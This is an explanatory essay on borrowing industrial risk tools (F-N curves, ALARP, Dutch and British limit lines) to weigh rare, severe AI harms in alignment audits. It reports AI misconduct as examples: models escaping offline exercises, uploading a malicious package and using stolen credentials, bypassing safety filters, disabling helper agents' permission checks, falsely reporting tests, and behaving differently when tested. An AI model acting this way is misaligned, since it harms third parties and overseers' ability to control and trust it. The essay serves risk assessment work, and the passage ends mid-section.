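# Societal risk criteria, F-N curves and irreversibility as models for weighting AI harms

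## Why an auditor might borrow risk criteria from industrial safety

Societal risk criteria are rules that safety regulators use to judge hazards that seldom cause an accident but could kill many people at once, such as chemical plants, dams and flood defences. Dutch and British regulators have used such rules for decades, and to write them they had to decide explicitly whether one accident that kills a hundred people is worse than a hundred accidents that kill one person each. Auditors of artificial intelligence (AI) models face a similar problem. A model may make small errors every day and do something seriously harmful once in millions of uses, and the auditor has to weigh both in a single judgement.

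### What an alignment audit examines

An alignment audit examines how an AI model tends to behave rather than what it is able to do. The auditor looks for conduct that the developer and users did not want, such as lying, gaming the score on a task, or breaking out of a sealed test environment. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, reports that the company generated tens of thousands of targeted test transcripts before release. Experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand, other models reviewed many more, and staff monitored what the model did in the company's own work.

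The findings varied widely in seriousness. Among the milder ones, the model was more likely than its recent predecessors to say something false when instructed to, if the falsehood seemed nearly harmless. More seriously, monitoring found it working around safety filters and, very rarely, launching helper agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual model responses). At a rate just under 0.01%, 10 million responses would still include almost 1,000 such cases.

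Audits of earlier models had already missed worse behaviour. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises that should have run offline. In the most worrying one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It conceded that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", although earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same recklessness.

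An auditor has to turn observations like these into an audit verdict, an overall judgement on the model, and the field has no settled method for doing so. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers mostly accept or reject risks one at a time and leave the combination implicit. An auditor could add up the risks with weights, or could reject the whole model for a single unacceptable risk. The paper lists whether one such risk is enough as an unanswered question. In practice, these decisions rest on judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which reviews the documentation for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) called the company's risk ratings "ultimately" a matter of "vibes", but tentatively agreed with the "low" rating for misalignment and granted that most such decisions turn out well.

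An auditor might borrow risk criteria from industrial safety because its practitioners wrote their rules down. According to Ziosi and colleagues, safety-critical industries express risk as severity times likelihood and set a limit in advance. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. An auditor can learn from such a threshold that a harm has become possible, but not how often to expect it.

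### Two models with the same expected harm

Suppose two models each carry out 10 million tasks a year. Model A misbehaves in 1 task in 1,000 and does 1 unit of harm each time. Model B misbehaves in 1 task in 10 million and does 10,000 units of harm each time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 10 million | 10 million |
| Rate of misbehaviour | 1 in 1,000 tasks | 1 in 10 million tasks |
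| Events per year | 10,000 | 1 |
| Harm per event | 1 unit | 10,000 units |
| Expected harm per year | 10,000 units | 10,000 units |

The last row is the expected harm, which is the yearly frequency f of each kind of event times its harm h, added up over all kinds of event (f₁h₁ + f₂h₂ + f₃h₃ and so on). Each model here has only one kind of event, so the sum has a single term, which is 10,000 units for both models.

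An auditor who cares only about the long-run total has to give the two models the same verdict, but their harm would vary very differently from year to year. If the events are independent, Model A's yearly harm stays within about 200 units of 10,000 in 95% of years. Model B does no harm in 37% of years, causes one severe event in another 37%, and causes two or more in the remaining 26%. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives a similar example. One system has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year and kills one person when it fails; another has a 1 in 10,000 chance and kills a hundred. Both cause 0.01 deaths a year on average, but the standard deviation of yearly deaths is about ten times as large for the second. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed a criterion that adds a multiple of this standard deviation to the expected deaths, so the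 second system scores worse.

The example generously assumes that auditors can place every kind of misbehaviour on one scale. Regulators of chemical plants largely avoid this difficulty by counting deaths. AI harms include financial loss from cyberattacks, erosion of trust and discrimination, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that these may seem impossible to compare. If an auditor cannot defend the figure of 10,000 units for Model B's failure, no risk criterion will solve that problem.

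### Individual risk and societal risk

Safety engineers assess both the individual risk and the societal risk of a hazard. Individual risk is the yearly probability that the hazard kills a particular person, calculated by multiplying the chance of an accident by the chance that the accident would kill that person. Societal risk is the relation between how often accidents happen and how many people each one harms. According to TU Delft, limits on individual risk exist for fairness, so that nobody bears a disproportionate share of the danger, and limits on societal risk exist to restrain large accidents.

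The textbook illustrates the difference with a car that has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. A buyer may well accept that, since the average risk of dying in Dutch traffic is about 4 in 100,000. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, the fault kills one person a century on average. If it sells 10 million, each owner's risk is the same, but the fault kills 100 people a year, and the public may well object.

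The same arithmetic applies to a widely used model. Someone who gives Model B 1,000 tasks a year has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off a severe event that year, which may look tolerable. At 10 million tasks a year the model produces one such event annually, and at 10 billion it would produce a thousand. The harm may also fall on someone other than the person who set the task, as it did on the owners of the fifteen systems that installed the PyPI package. A low risk per task or per user is therefore little guide to the risk from the model as a whole.

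The car example leaves out the part of societal risk that concerns many deaths in a single event. Its 100 deaths could happen one at a time on different roads, and they would still be fully counted in expected harm. Growth in the number of users is a reason to multiply the harm per user by the number of users, but counting a single large event for more than the harm in it needs a separate argument.

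### What the borrowed tools are for

An F-N curve plots the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people against N, with both axes on logarithmic scales. Models A and B have the same expected harm, but their curves are quite different when N counts units of harm instead of deaths. A's curve starts at 10,000 events a year and ends at size 1, while B's stays at one event a year up to size 10,000. Regulators draw a limit line on the plot and check whether the hazard's curve stays below it.

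Scale aversion means giving one event that harms N people more weight than N events that harm one person each, even though the number of people harmed is the same. TU Delft compares 1,000 people dying in one explosion with 1,000 dying in separate traffic accidents, and reports that steeper limit lines are motivated by public aversion to large death tolls. This reaction doesn't settle whether an auditor should weight harms the same way, which is contested.

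ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this test, whoever runs a hazard must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test sorts risks into those that nothing can justify, those to reduce where practicable, and those low enough to accept without further treatment. An auditor who applies it asks whether the developer has done enough to reduce the risk, and so can judge Models A and B differently even if their harms count equally. If a cheap filter would stop B's failure but no affordable measure would stop A's, only B's developer has failed to take a practicable precaution.

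Irreversible harm is harm that nobody can undo at an acceptable cost. To assess it, the auditor asks what would remain possible after the event. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already treats reversible and irreversible threats under separate headings. Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Option value can justify a delay even where the expected harm is modest.

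### Three reasons for caution that people often confuse

An auditor who feels uneasy about Model B may want to apply a severity weight, a multiplier that makes a severe event count for more than in proportion to its size. The unease can have three sources, and a multiplier suits only some of them.

One reason to give a large harm extra weight is that it is worse than its size suggests. This view, called scale aversion, does not depend on uncertainty. An auditor who knew Model B's failure rate exactly could still hold that 10,000 units of harm in one event are worse than 10,000 units spread over a year. Scale aversion is easily confused with the claim that the auditor has measured the event wrongly. If a stolen database does more damage than 10,000 wrong answers, the remedy is to enter a larger number for the harm. Adding a severity weight to the corrected number needs a separate argument,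 or the auditor counts the same damage twice.

Another reason is that the estimate is uncertain, as it nearly always is for rare events. In 50,000 test tasks, Model A would produce about 50 lapses, enough for a fair estimate of the rate. Model B would have a 99.5% chance of producing no severe events in the same tests. A model that failed a hundred times as often as B would still have about a 61% chance of producing none.

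Larger samples help only if the tests resemble real use. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that an audit can measure only what its way of generating data exposes. A collection of ready-made answer pairs, for instance, cannot show how often a model would ask for clarification of its own accord. The four Claude incidents comprised seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million of the transcripts that Anthropic searched. Yet in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two figures cover different models and different sorts of misconduct, so they do not estimate the same rate. They do show that a behaviour can be very rare overall and common in one setting, here a hacking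 exercise with internet access and the usual safeguards off.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal states linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) complained that the company gave almost no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, an auditor cannot correct the observed rates.

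Much of this uncertainty belongs in the calculation of expected harm. Suppose an auditor thinks it 90% likely that Model B fails once a year and 10% likely that it fails a hundred times a year. The expected number of failures is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100, or 10.9 a year, and the expected harm is 109,000 units. That is almost eleven times the expected harm at one failure a year, without any severity weight, and better data could lower the estimate again.

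Published risk ratings show how easily uncertainty gets mixed up with the size of the harm. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the incidents. In its September assessment of those incidents, the company added that they had changed its view of how severe the consequences could be. The first is a reason for more testing and a wider margin, and the second is a reason for a higher estimate of harm, but neither is an argument for scale aversion.

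The remaining source of unease is that nobody can undo the harm, and the size of a harm is a poor guide to whether it can be undone. An outage that stops a million people from working for an hour may do no lasting damage, while the loss of one family's only photographs affects few people but is permanent. One of the four incidents involved both reversible and irreversible damage. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it had mistaken for the fictional target of its exercise, deleted records and downloaded user data in bulk. A company with good backups can restore deleted records, but it has no comparable way to ensure that every copy of the downloaded data is destroyed. The useful response to irreversible harm is often a preventive measure, such as a slower release or a requirement for human approval, and giving the harm more weight in the verdict does not by itself bring about either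 one.

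## Drawing the frequency and severity curve from audit data

Few plants run long enough to have a record of their own worst accidents, so engineers build an F-N curve from a list of possible accidents. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gave the procedure its classic form. The analyst lists what can go wrong and records each scenario in a row of a table, with its likelihood and consequences. An auditor of an AI model can follow the same procedure, but almost every step rests on assumptions that are harder to defend.

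### Building the curve for a chemical plant

A hypothetical plant stores a flammable liquid and a toxic gas. The analyst lists five accident scenarios, estimates the frequency and number of deaths for each, and sorts them from most deaths to fewest. The last column is the running total of the frequencies, starting from the top. Frequencies are per million years of operation to avoid long decimals.

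| Scenario | Deaths | Frequency | Frequency of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic gas cloud reaches housing | 200 | 5 | 5 |
| Vapour cloud explosion | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| Storage tank fire | 10 | 200 | 235 |
| Pipe leak with flash fire | 3 | 1,000 | 1,235 |
| Pump fire | 1 | 5,000 | 6,235 |

The explosion has a frequency of 30 and the gas cloud, which kills more people, has a frequency of 5, so accidents with at least 40 deaths have a frequency of 35. To draw the curve, the analyst plots the last column against the number of deaths, both on logarithmic scales. The curve is a staircase that descends from 6,235 at one death to 5 at 200 deaths, where it ends. Kaplan and Garrick regarded such a staircase as an approximation to a smooth curve, because each scenario is a category. A "pipe leak", for example, covers holes of every size, each with slightly different consequences.

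Multiplying each frequency by its number of deaths and adding the results gives the plant's potential loss of life, which is 12,200 deaths per million years, or 0.0122 a year. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, another chapter of the engineering textbook, notes that this equals the area under the F-N curve. Readers can't judge that area by eye on logarithmic scales, because the step from 1 to 10 deaths is as wide as the step from 100 to 1,000.

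Kaplan and Garrick defined risk as the whole curve. They objected to defining it as probability times consequence, because the product can be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent mishap. They also admitted that there is often no obvious way to rank two different curves. This is true of models A and B, whose curves cross. The plot shows how the models differ, but an auditor who calls one worse still has to give a reason.

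### Why regulators add the frequencies up

Early analysts plotted each scenario as a separate point. They could calculate only a limited number of scenarios, so they divided the total probability of failure among a few representative ones. According to *Better science does not make decisions easier* (Ale, 2014), a retrospective on almost forty years in Dutch risk analysis, this method failed because the cloud of points changed shape with the size of the classes analysts had chosen. The cumulative curve, which Farmer had introduced for nuclear reactors in 1967, was much more stable, and the Dutch government adopted it.

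Suppose the analyst splits the vapour cloud explosion at the plant in the table into ten scenarios, one for each wind direction, and each still kills 40 people. A plot of separate points then shows ten points at a frequency of 3 instead of one at 30, which makes explosions look ten times rarer. On the cumulative curve, the frequency of at least 40 deaths is still 35 (5 + 10 × 3).

An audit report can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an auditor expects a model to break into an outside system once a year, and the report divides these break-ins into ten equally likely categories by type of victim, such as banks, hospitals and software firms. Each category is then expected once in ten years. Someone who checks the report line by line, perhaps against a limit for each line, finds nothing severe that happens more than once a decade, but the cumulative curve still shows one event a year at that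 severity. Ale warned that many risk matrices, the coloured grids that companies use to score hazards by likelihood and severity, are not cumulative, so their results depend on how the user defines the scenarios.

The choice of categories can distort the curve even when the frequencies are added up. If the plant's analyst merges the explosion and the gas cloud into one "major release" and gives it their average of about 63 deaths, the expected deaths stay the same, but the curve ends at 63 and no longer shows the accident that kills 200. An auditor who files all unauthorised actions under one heading with one average severity makes the same mistake. The categories must also not overlap. If a model breaks into a system and then lies about it, the auditor should record the incident on one line with its total harm to avoid counting it twice.

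### Turning test results into events per year

The table below does the same for an invented model that carries out 10 million tasks a year. This model has the frequent small errors of Model A, the rare severe failure of Model B, and three behaviours in between.

| Behaviour | Harm per event (units) | Rate in real use | Events per year | Events per year of at least this harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
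| Breaks into an outside system | 10,000 | 1 in 10 million tasks | 1 | 1 |
| Leaks a client's confidential data | 1,000 | 1 in 5 million | 2 | 3 |
| Deletes files without permission | 200 | 1 in 1 million | 10 | 13 |
| Reports passing a test it never ran | 10 | 1 in 50,000 | 200 | 213 |
| Gives a false answer on a minor point | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,213 |

The expected harm is 26,000 units a year, of which the most frequent behaviour and the rarest contribute 10,000 each.

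Listing the behaviours assumes that the auditor has thought of them all. Kaplan and Garrick faced this criticism over nuclear reactors and answered it by adding a category called "other" for every scenario that nobody has yet imagined. This category also needs a frequency, and the fact that no such event has happened so far is always available as evidence about it.

To get events per year, the auditor multiplies the rate per task by the number of tasks per year. *Dragons, black swans and decisions* (Ale, Hartford and Slater, 2020) does the same for air travel. A 1 in 5 million chance of a crash per flight and some 37 million flights a year give about seven crashes a year, though the paper reports nine. For an AI model, this calculation assumes that a test run offers the same opportunities for misconduct as a real task. An agent that works unsupervised for a day has far more opportunities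 than a chatbot that answers one question, so an auditor may need a rate per hour or per action instead.

Audit tests are usually harsher than real use, because auditors look for situations that provoke misconduct. Suppose a model breaks into outside systems in 2 of 1,000 runs of a deliberately tempting hacking exercise. If all 10 million tasks a year resembled the exercise, the model would cause 20,000 break-ins. If only 1 in 20,000 does, the rate in real use is 2/1,000 × 1/20,000, or 1 in 10 million, and the model should cause one break-in a year. In general, the auditor multiplies the rate in each kind of situation by that kind's share of real tasks and adds up the products. This assumes that the shares are right and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. The example also assumes that the model never breaks in during ordinary tasks, which is a strong assumption to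 make about millions of them.

An auditor can avoid much of this correction by testing on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes such a test at OpenAI, which used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The researchers took conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After each release, they ran the same checks on real traffic and compared the results.

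The forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4, a model from early 2026, was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors arose because the simulated environment differed from the real one, and the researchers estimated that a perfect copy of the real environment would have cut the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. Simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate on average. The simulation did better mainly where rates had changed, which is where auditors most need a forecast.

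Traditional test suites were unrealistic. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it classed at least 98.9% of runs from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Outside auditors rarely have a developer's private logs, but the method also worked with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, although the forecasts' average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and systems outside the conversation. The team had another model imitate those systems' responses, and with enough background information the imitation fooled a judging model about half the time. These results are encouraging for common misbehaviour, but they don't yet establish that the forecasts hold for the severe events at the right-hand end of the curve.

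The analyst must also choose what the severity axis measures. TU Delft notes that any measurable quantity can replace deaths, and engineers call a plot of financial damage an FD curve. Environmental harm is harder to plot. An analyst can measure the area of wetland that a flood covers, but this may misstate the damage because the same area may recover quickly or slowly. A count of leaked records has the same defect, because a thousand leaked email addresses and a thousand leaked medical files are not equally harmful.

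Where no exchange rate between kinds of harm is defensible, an auditor can draw a separate curve for each kind, such as money lost and people whose private data leaked. Kaplan and Garrick proposed a surface over two axes of damage. In their example, a trainload of spent nuclear fuel, they tabulate the probability that at least a given number of people receive at least a given dose of radiation. Separate curves don't yield a single total, so someone still has to compare the harms when reaching the verdict.

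Severity depends on the surroundings as well as the behaviour. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates major industrial hazards under rules known as COMAH. According to HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, identical installations in different surroundings present the same hazard, but the severity of the consequences differs. Similarly, a model that deletes files without permission does little harm in a student's practice folder and a great deal in a hospital's records. An auditor who assigns a severity of 200 units to every deletion is assuming a particular mix of customers, and should redraw the curve when that mix changes.

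### What a clean test record can establish

The top row of the table gives the break-in a rate of 1 in 10 million, which no audit of ordinary size could confirm. Suppose the auditor runs 10,000 realistic tasks and sees no break-in. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance is 5%. Solving e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n, or 3 in 10,000 for this audit.

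For 10,000 clean runs the bound is 3 in 10,000, or up to 3,000 break-ins a year at 10 million tasks. At 10,000 units each, 3,000 break-ins would do 30 million units of harm, compared with 10,000 units in the table. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10 million, the auditor would need about 30 million clean runs, three times the model's yearly workload. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of real use with a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

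The calculation optimistically assumes that the grader catches every break-in and that the runs are independent. If the grader misses half the break-ins, the bound doubles. An auditor who repeats 100 scenarios 100 times each has 10,000 runs but only 100 different scenarios. If some scenarios always provoke a break-in and others never do, a record with no break-ins limits the share of dangerous scenarios only to about 3 in 100.

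A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the auditor must decide how to treat an event that never occurred in testing. The auditor can plot the upper bound, 3,000 a year, or apply the adjustment that Williams and colleagues used when they calculated error ratios, which estimates the rate for K events in N runs as (K + ½)/(N + 1). For no events in 10,000 runs, that is about 1 in 20,000, or 500 a year. Leaving the event off the plot in effect sets its frequency to zero. These three conventions produce very different curves from the same test record, so the auditor should state in the report which one was used.

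Kaplan and Garrick preferred to combine the clean record with other knowledge through Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability with new evidence. For a power plant, they would start from general engineering knowledge and the history of similar plants, then update with the plant's own record. Suppose an auditor has seen earlier models break into an outside system once in 10 million tasks and treats that history as directly relevant. Adding 10,000 clean runs of the new model changes the estimate to about 1 in 10.01 million, a reduction of 0.1%. Nearly all the information comes from the older models, so the estimate is useful only if the new model resembles them. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1, so the records of earlier models contained no instances of it.

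A clean record can also mislead because training may make a harmful behaviour rare without removing it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes undesirable outputs as frequent in freshly trained models until further training and guardrails make them improbable. The behaviour then sits at a lower frequency on the curve, but it can still appear again under heavy use.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

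Several research groups have tried to estimate rare behaviour without waiting for it to occur. A model's replies vary randomly, so a query it almost always refuses may still produce a harmful answer once in a million attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability of a harmful answer, called the elicitation probability, for many queries and studied how the highest values grew as the number of queries increased.

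Let p be the elicitation probability that only 1 query in n exceeds. They found that, for large n, −ln p shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose p is 1 in a million for the top query in 100, and 1 in 10,000 for the top query in 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the pattern continues, it falls to 6.1 for the top query in 10,000 and 4.1 for the top query in 100,000, which are probabilities of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. An auditor who had tested 1,000 queries and seen only refusals would have reason to expect trouble at 100,000.

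Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. In most of these tests they calculated the probability of a specific harmful text, which takes less computation than collecting thousands of replies. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Forecasts that simply assumed the scores follow a normal distribution did worse, and they underestimated the highest risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. The result supports a warning from Ale and colleagues that a normal distribution falls away quickly, which can lead people to treat the improbable as impossible.

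The method also worked for misaligned choices, including seeking power and avoiding shutdown, but only in multiple-choice questions. It fits its line through only the ten highest values, gives no margin of error and assumes that real queries resemble the test queries. The researchers did not check it beyond a thousandfold increase in scale. An auditor extrapolating from 10,000 test runs to 10 million tasks would be at that limit, and would be studying behaviour far more complicated than multiple-choice answers.

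Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the small probabilities directly in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more readily, then sampled from this unsafe version. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, so an answer made 1,000 times as likely by the alteration counts as a thousandth of an event. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would need if they repeatedly sampled the original model.

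Their results cast doubt on tests that ask each question once. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Paraphrasing one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes also raised the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 19%, so a rate measured on one wording is a poor estimate of the rate in use. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors often lack. The experiments covered single replies from small models rather than long tasks by agents.

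*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring an F-N curve, using only prompts and replies. The method starts with a random batch of prompts, keeps the tenth that provoke the most severe behaviour, generates variations on those, and repeats. A test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 measured severity as the length of a runaway reply in tokens, the word fragments that models process. A tenth of replies reached 878 tokens in the first batch, 1,719 in the second and 8,118 in the third. About a third of replies in the fourth and last batch reached 20,000. The probability of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or roughly 1 in 3,000. Each threshold and its probability give one point on a cumulative curve.

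The estimate took 3,700 replies, and plain sampling with that many would have found only about one reply of that length. But the prompts were strings of tokens that a formula produced from random numbers, and changing the formula's source model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues state that their figures are not rates for real use. They also studied only excessive length and repetition, which are easy to measure and far less serious than a break-in.

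*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score the accuracy of estimates for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, the range that matters for Model B. It concerns the chance of a specific output, whereas a break-in may take hundreds of steps and many forms. An auditor can use these methods to find out whether severe misconduct by agents is more likely than a clean record suggests, but has little basis for quoting a precise frequency.

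### When every copy shares the same flaw

The calculations so far treat each failure as a separate event. But copies of an AI model are identical, so a situation that makes one copy fail is likely to make others fail too. If Model A's 10,000 yearly failures are unrelated, its curve ends at 1 unit of harm. Suppose instead that a single trigger, such as a faulty update or a web page that many copies read on the same day, causes 10,000 failures together, and that this happens once a year on average. Model A then causes one event a year of 10,000 units. Its curve is now the same as Model B's, although its failure rate per task and expected harm haven't changed.

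In intermediate cases, where each trigger affects k tasks, the number of events falls by a factor of k and the harm per event rises by the same factor. With k = 100, Model A would cause 100 events a year of 100 units each. An auditor can't estimate k from the usual test results, because tests normally run one task at a time. The auditor also needs to know about the deployment, including how many copies receive the same input and how long a fault can continue before someone stops it.

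A shared flaw makes every copy of a system vulnerable, but it takes a shared trigger to turn the separate failures into one large event. Ale and colleagues recall that it took two fatal crashes for people to recognise the problem with MCAS, the automatic control software in the Boeing 737 Max. The flaw was present throughout the fleet, but the crashes happened on separate flights months apart and would appear as two accidents on an F-N curve. Calculator hacking was similar. At GPT-5.4's real rate of 35.2 per 100,000 replies, 10 million replies would contain about 3,500 cases, scattered among unconnected conversations.

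Auditors therefore need to define an event explicitly. If a bad update causes 10,000 small losses over a week, an auditor might record one event or 10,000, and under a rule that penalises large events, that choice could decide the verdict. It is sensible to count harms as one event if they had a common trigger and one intervention could have stopped them all. Even then, 10,000 small losses in different households may not be as bad as one loss that ruins a company, so the auditor may need to adjust the sum before plotting it on the severity axis.

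### Weak data and how to show it

Industrial F-N curves look more precise than the data used to draw them. Ale reports that the basic failure frequencies sometimes had a weak statistical foundation and sometimes came from "an afternoon negotiation between experts". For chemical plants, much of the data goes back to a few old papers and committee judgements, and later attempts produced nothing better. Users also forgot the conditions attached to the numbers. Some claimed a lower frequency of vessel failure because they had reduced vibration, although the standard figure already assumed no vibration. Regulators openly accept judgement where data are lacking. HSE's guidance for explosives sites, *Risk analyses or 'predictive' aspects of comah safety reports*, lets a small team of knowledgeable people estimate the likelihood and consequences of each major accident.

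AI auditors can run a model thousands of times, which these engineers cannot do with a chemical plant. This helps most with common behaviour. In 10,000 runs, the false answers in the table would appear about 10 times, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4,800 to 18,400 a year for their frequency. For the break-in, the same runs would give an interval from zero to several thousand a year. Auditors also have less history to draw on than the engineers, because a new model may replace the old one within months.

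Kaplan and Garrick's remedy was to draw a family of curves instead of one. The analyst assigns a probability distribution to each frequency, carries the distributions through the addition and plots several curves from the result. With three curves, for example, the true frequency might have a 10% chance of lying below the lowest, a 50% chance of lying below the middle one and a 90% chance of lying below the highest. For the audit in the table, the curves would lie close together at 1 unit of harm and far apart at 10,000. Readers could see that the data determine the left end of the plot and that the right end depends mostly on assumptions.

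Goerlandt and Reniers (2016), in *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams*, review several alternatives. An analyst can draw a box around each point to mark the range of likely values, or a bubble whose size indicates how weak the evidence is. Doubt about the data and models behind an estimate differs from uncertainty about whether an event will happen. The bubble shows this doubt, but the family of curves can miss it because a poor model can produce a narrow band. In one rating scheme they describe, uncertainty is high if the analysis relies on strong simplifying assumptions, data are missing or unreliable, experts disagree, or the process is poorly understood.

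The break-in estimate meets at least the first two conditions because it uses an assumed share of dangerous tasks and is not based on any directly observed events. An auditor who plots it should mark the evidence as weak and label the point with its source, such as a clean test record, an extrapolation or the history of earlier models. The false answers have about ten observed cases, so the auditor can rate that evidence as much stronger on the same plot.

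## Choosing a limit line from Dutch and British practice

Regulators use a limit line to set which frequencies on an F-N curve are too high, because the curve itself doesn't show this. F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, proposed an early and influential limit line for nuclear reactors in 1967. Farmer plotted the yearly frequency of accidental releases against their size, measured in curies of radioactive iodine-131. The line had a steepness of 1.5, so a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times as rare. It flattened for small releases, because frequent ones would be unwelcome even if they hurt nobody.

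Dutch and British regulators later set limits for deaths around chemical plants and similar sites. Their limits differ by a factor of 100 or more for accidents with at least 10 deaths, so an auditor who wants to use one needs to know where the numbers came from.

### The anchor, the slope and the cut-offs

To draw a limit line, a regulator chooses an anchor, a slope and cut-offs. The anchor is a number of deaths and the highest frequency allowed for it. The slope, or aversion exponent α, extends the limit from the anchor to accidents of other sizes. The cut-offs determine where the line begins and ends.

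Moving the anchor up or down changes the limit by the same factor at every accident size, while changing the slope has more effect the further an accident's size is from the anchor. Suppose a regulator allows accidents with 50 or more deaths once in 5,000 years. The limit for accidents with 1,000 or more deaths is then once in 100,000 years with an exponent of 1, and once in 2 million years with an exponent of 2. A regulator who has thought hard about one size of accident may therefore have set a limit for much larger ones largely without intending to.

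The minimum number of deaths that counts as societal risk can determine whether a project meets the criterion. Dutch rules for pipelines count only accidents that kill 10 or more people. When the engineering consultancy DNV KEMA assessed a Dutch gas pipeline, it found no accident that would kill that many. Under the rules the pipeline therefore had no societal risk, and it met the criterion however often smaller accidents might happen. Only the limit on individual risk applied to those.

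At the high-casualty end of the plot, the Flemish criterion for large chemical sites sets a maximum number of casualties. A site fails if an accident there could exceed that number, however improbable the accident is. Schaerlaekens (2025), in *Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied to land-use safety planning?*, reports that critics find it illogical to combine a limit on frequency with a limit that ignores frequency. They also complain that a company gets no credit for making the worst accident less likely, since it can meet the limit only by reducing the number of casualties that accident could cause.

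Schaerlaekens, who works for the Flemish government, defends the maximum with three rules from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A decision-maker should first dismiss extremely remote possibilities, then avoid catastrophes, and only then minimise the expected loss of life. On this view, a realistic accident with more than 1,000 casualties is a catastrophe that good planning can avoid. The defence therefore depends on somebody's judgement about which accidents are too remote to count. Schaerlaekens accepts this and wants analysts to disclose which scenarios they left out.

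An AI auditor who set a similar maximum would run into this difficulty. If the rule were that a model must never cause an event of 10,000 units or more, no test record could show that a model complies, because runs without such an event never rule out a low failure rate. The auditor would have to name a frequency below which an event no longer counts.

### How the Dutch line grew out of a dispute over filling stations

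The Dutch line for hazardous installations is F = 0.001 divided by N². It allows accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years, and accidents with 100 or more once in 10 million years. The government first developed it for filling stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), a car fuel stored under pressure that can explode.

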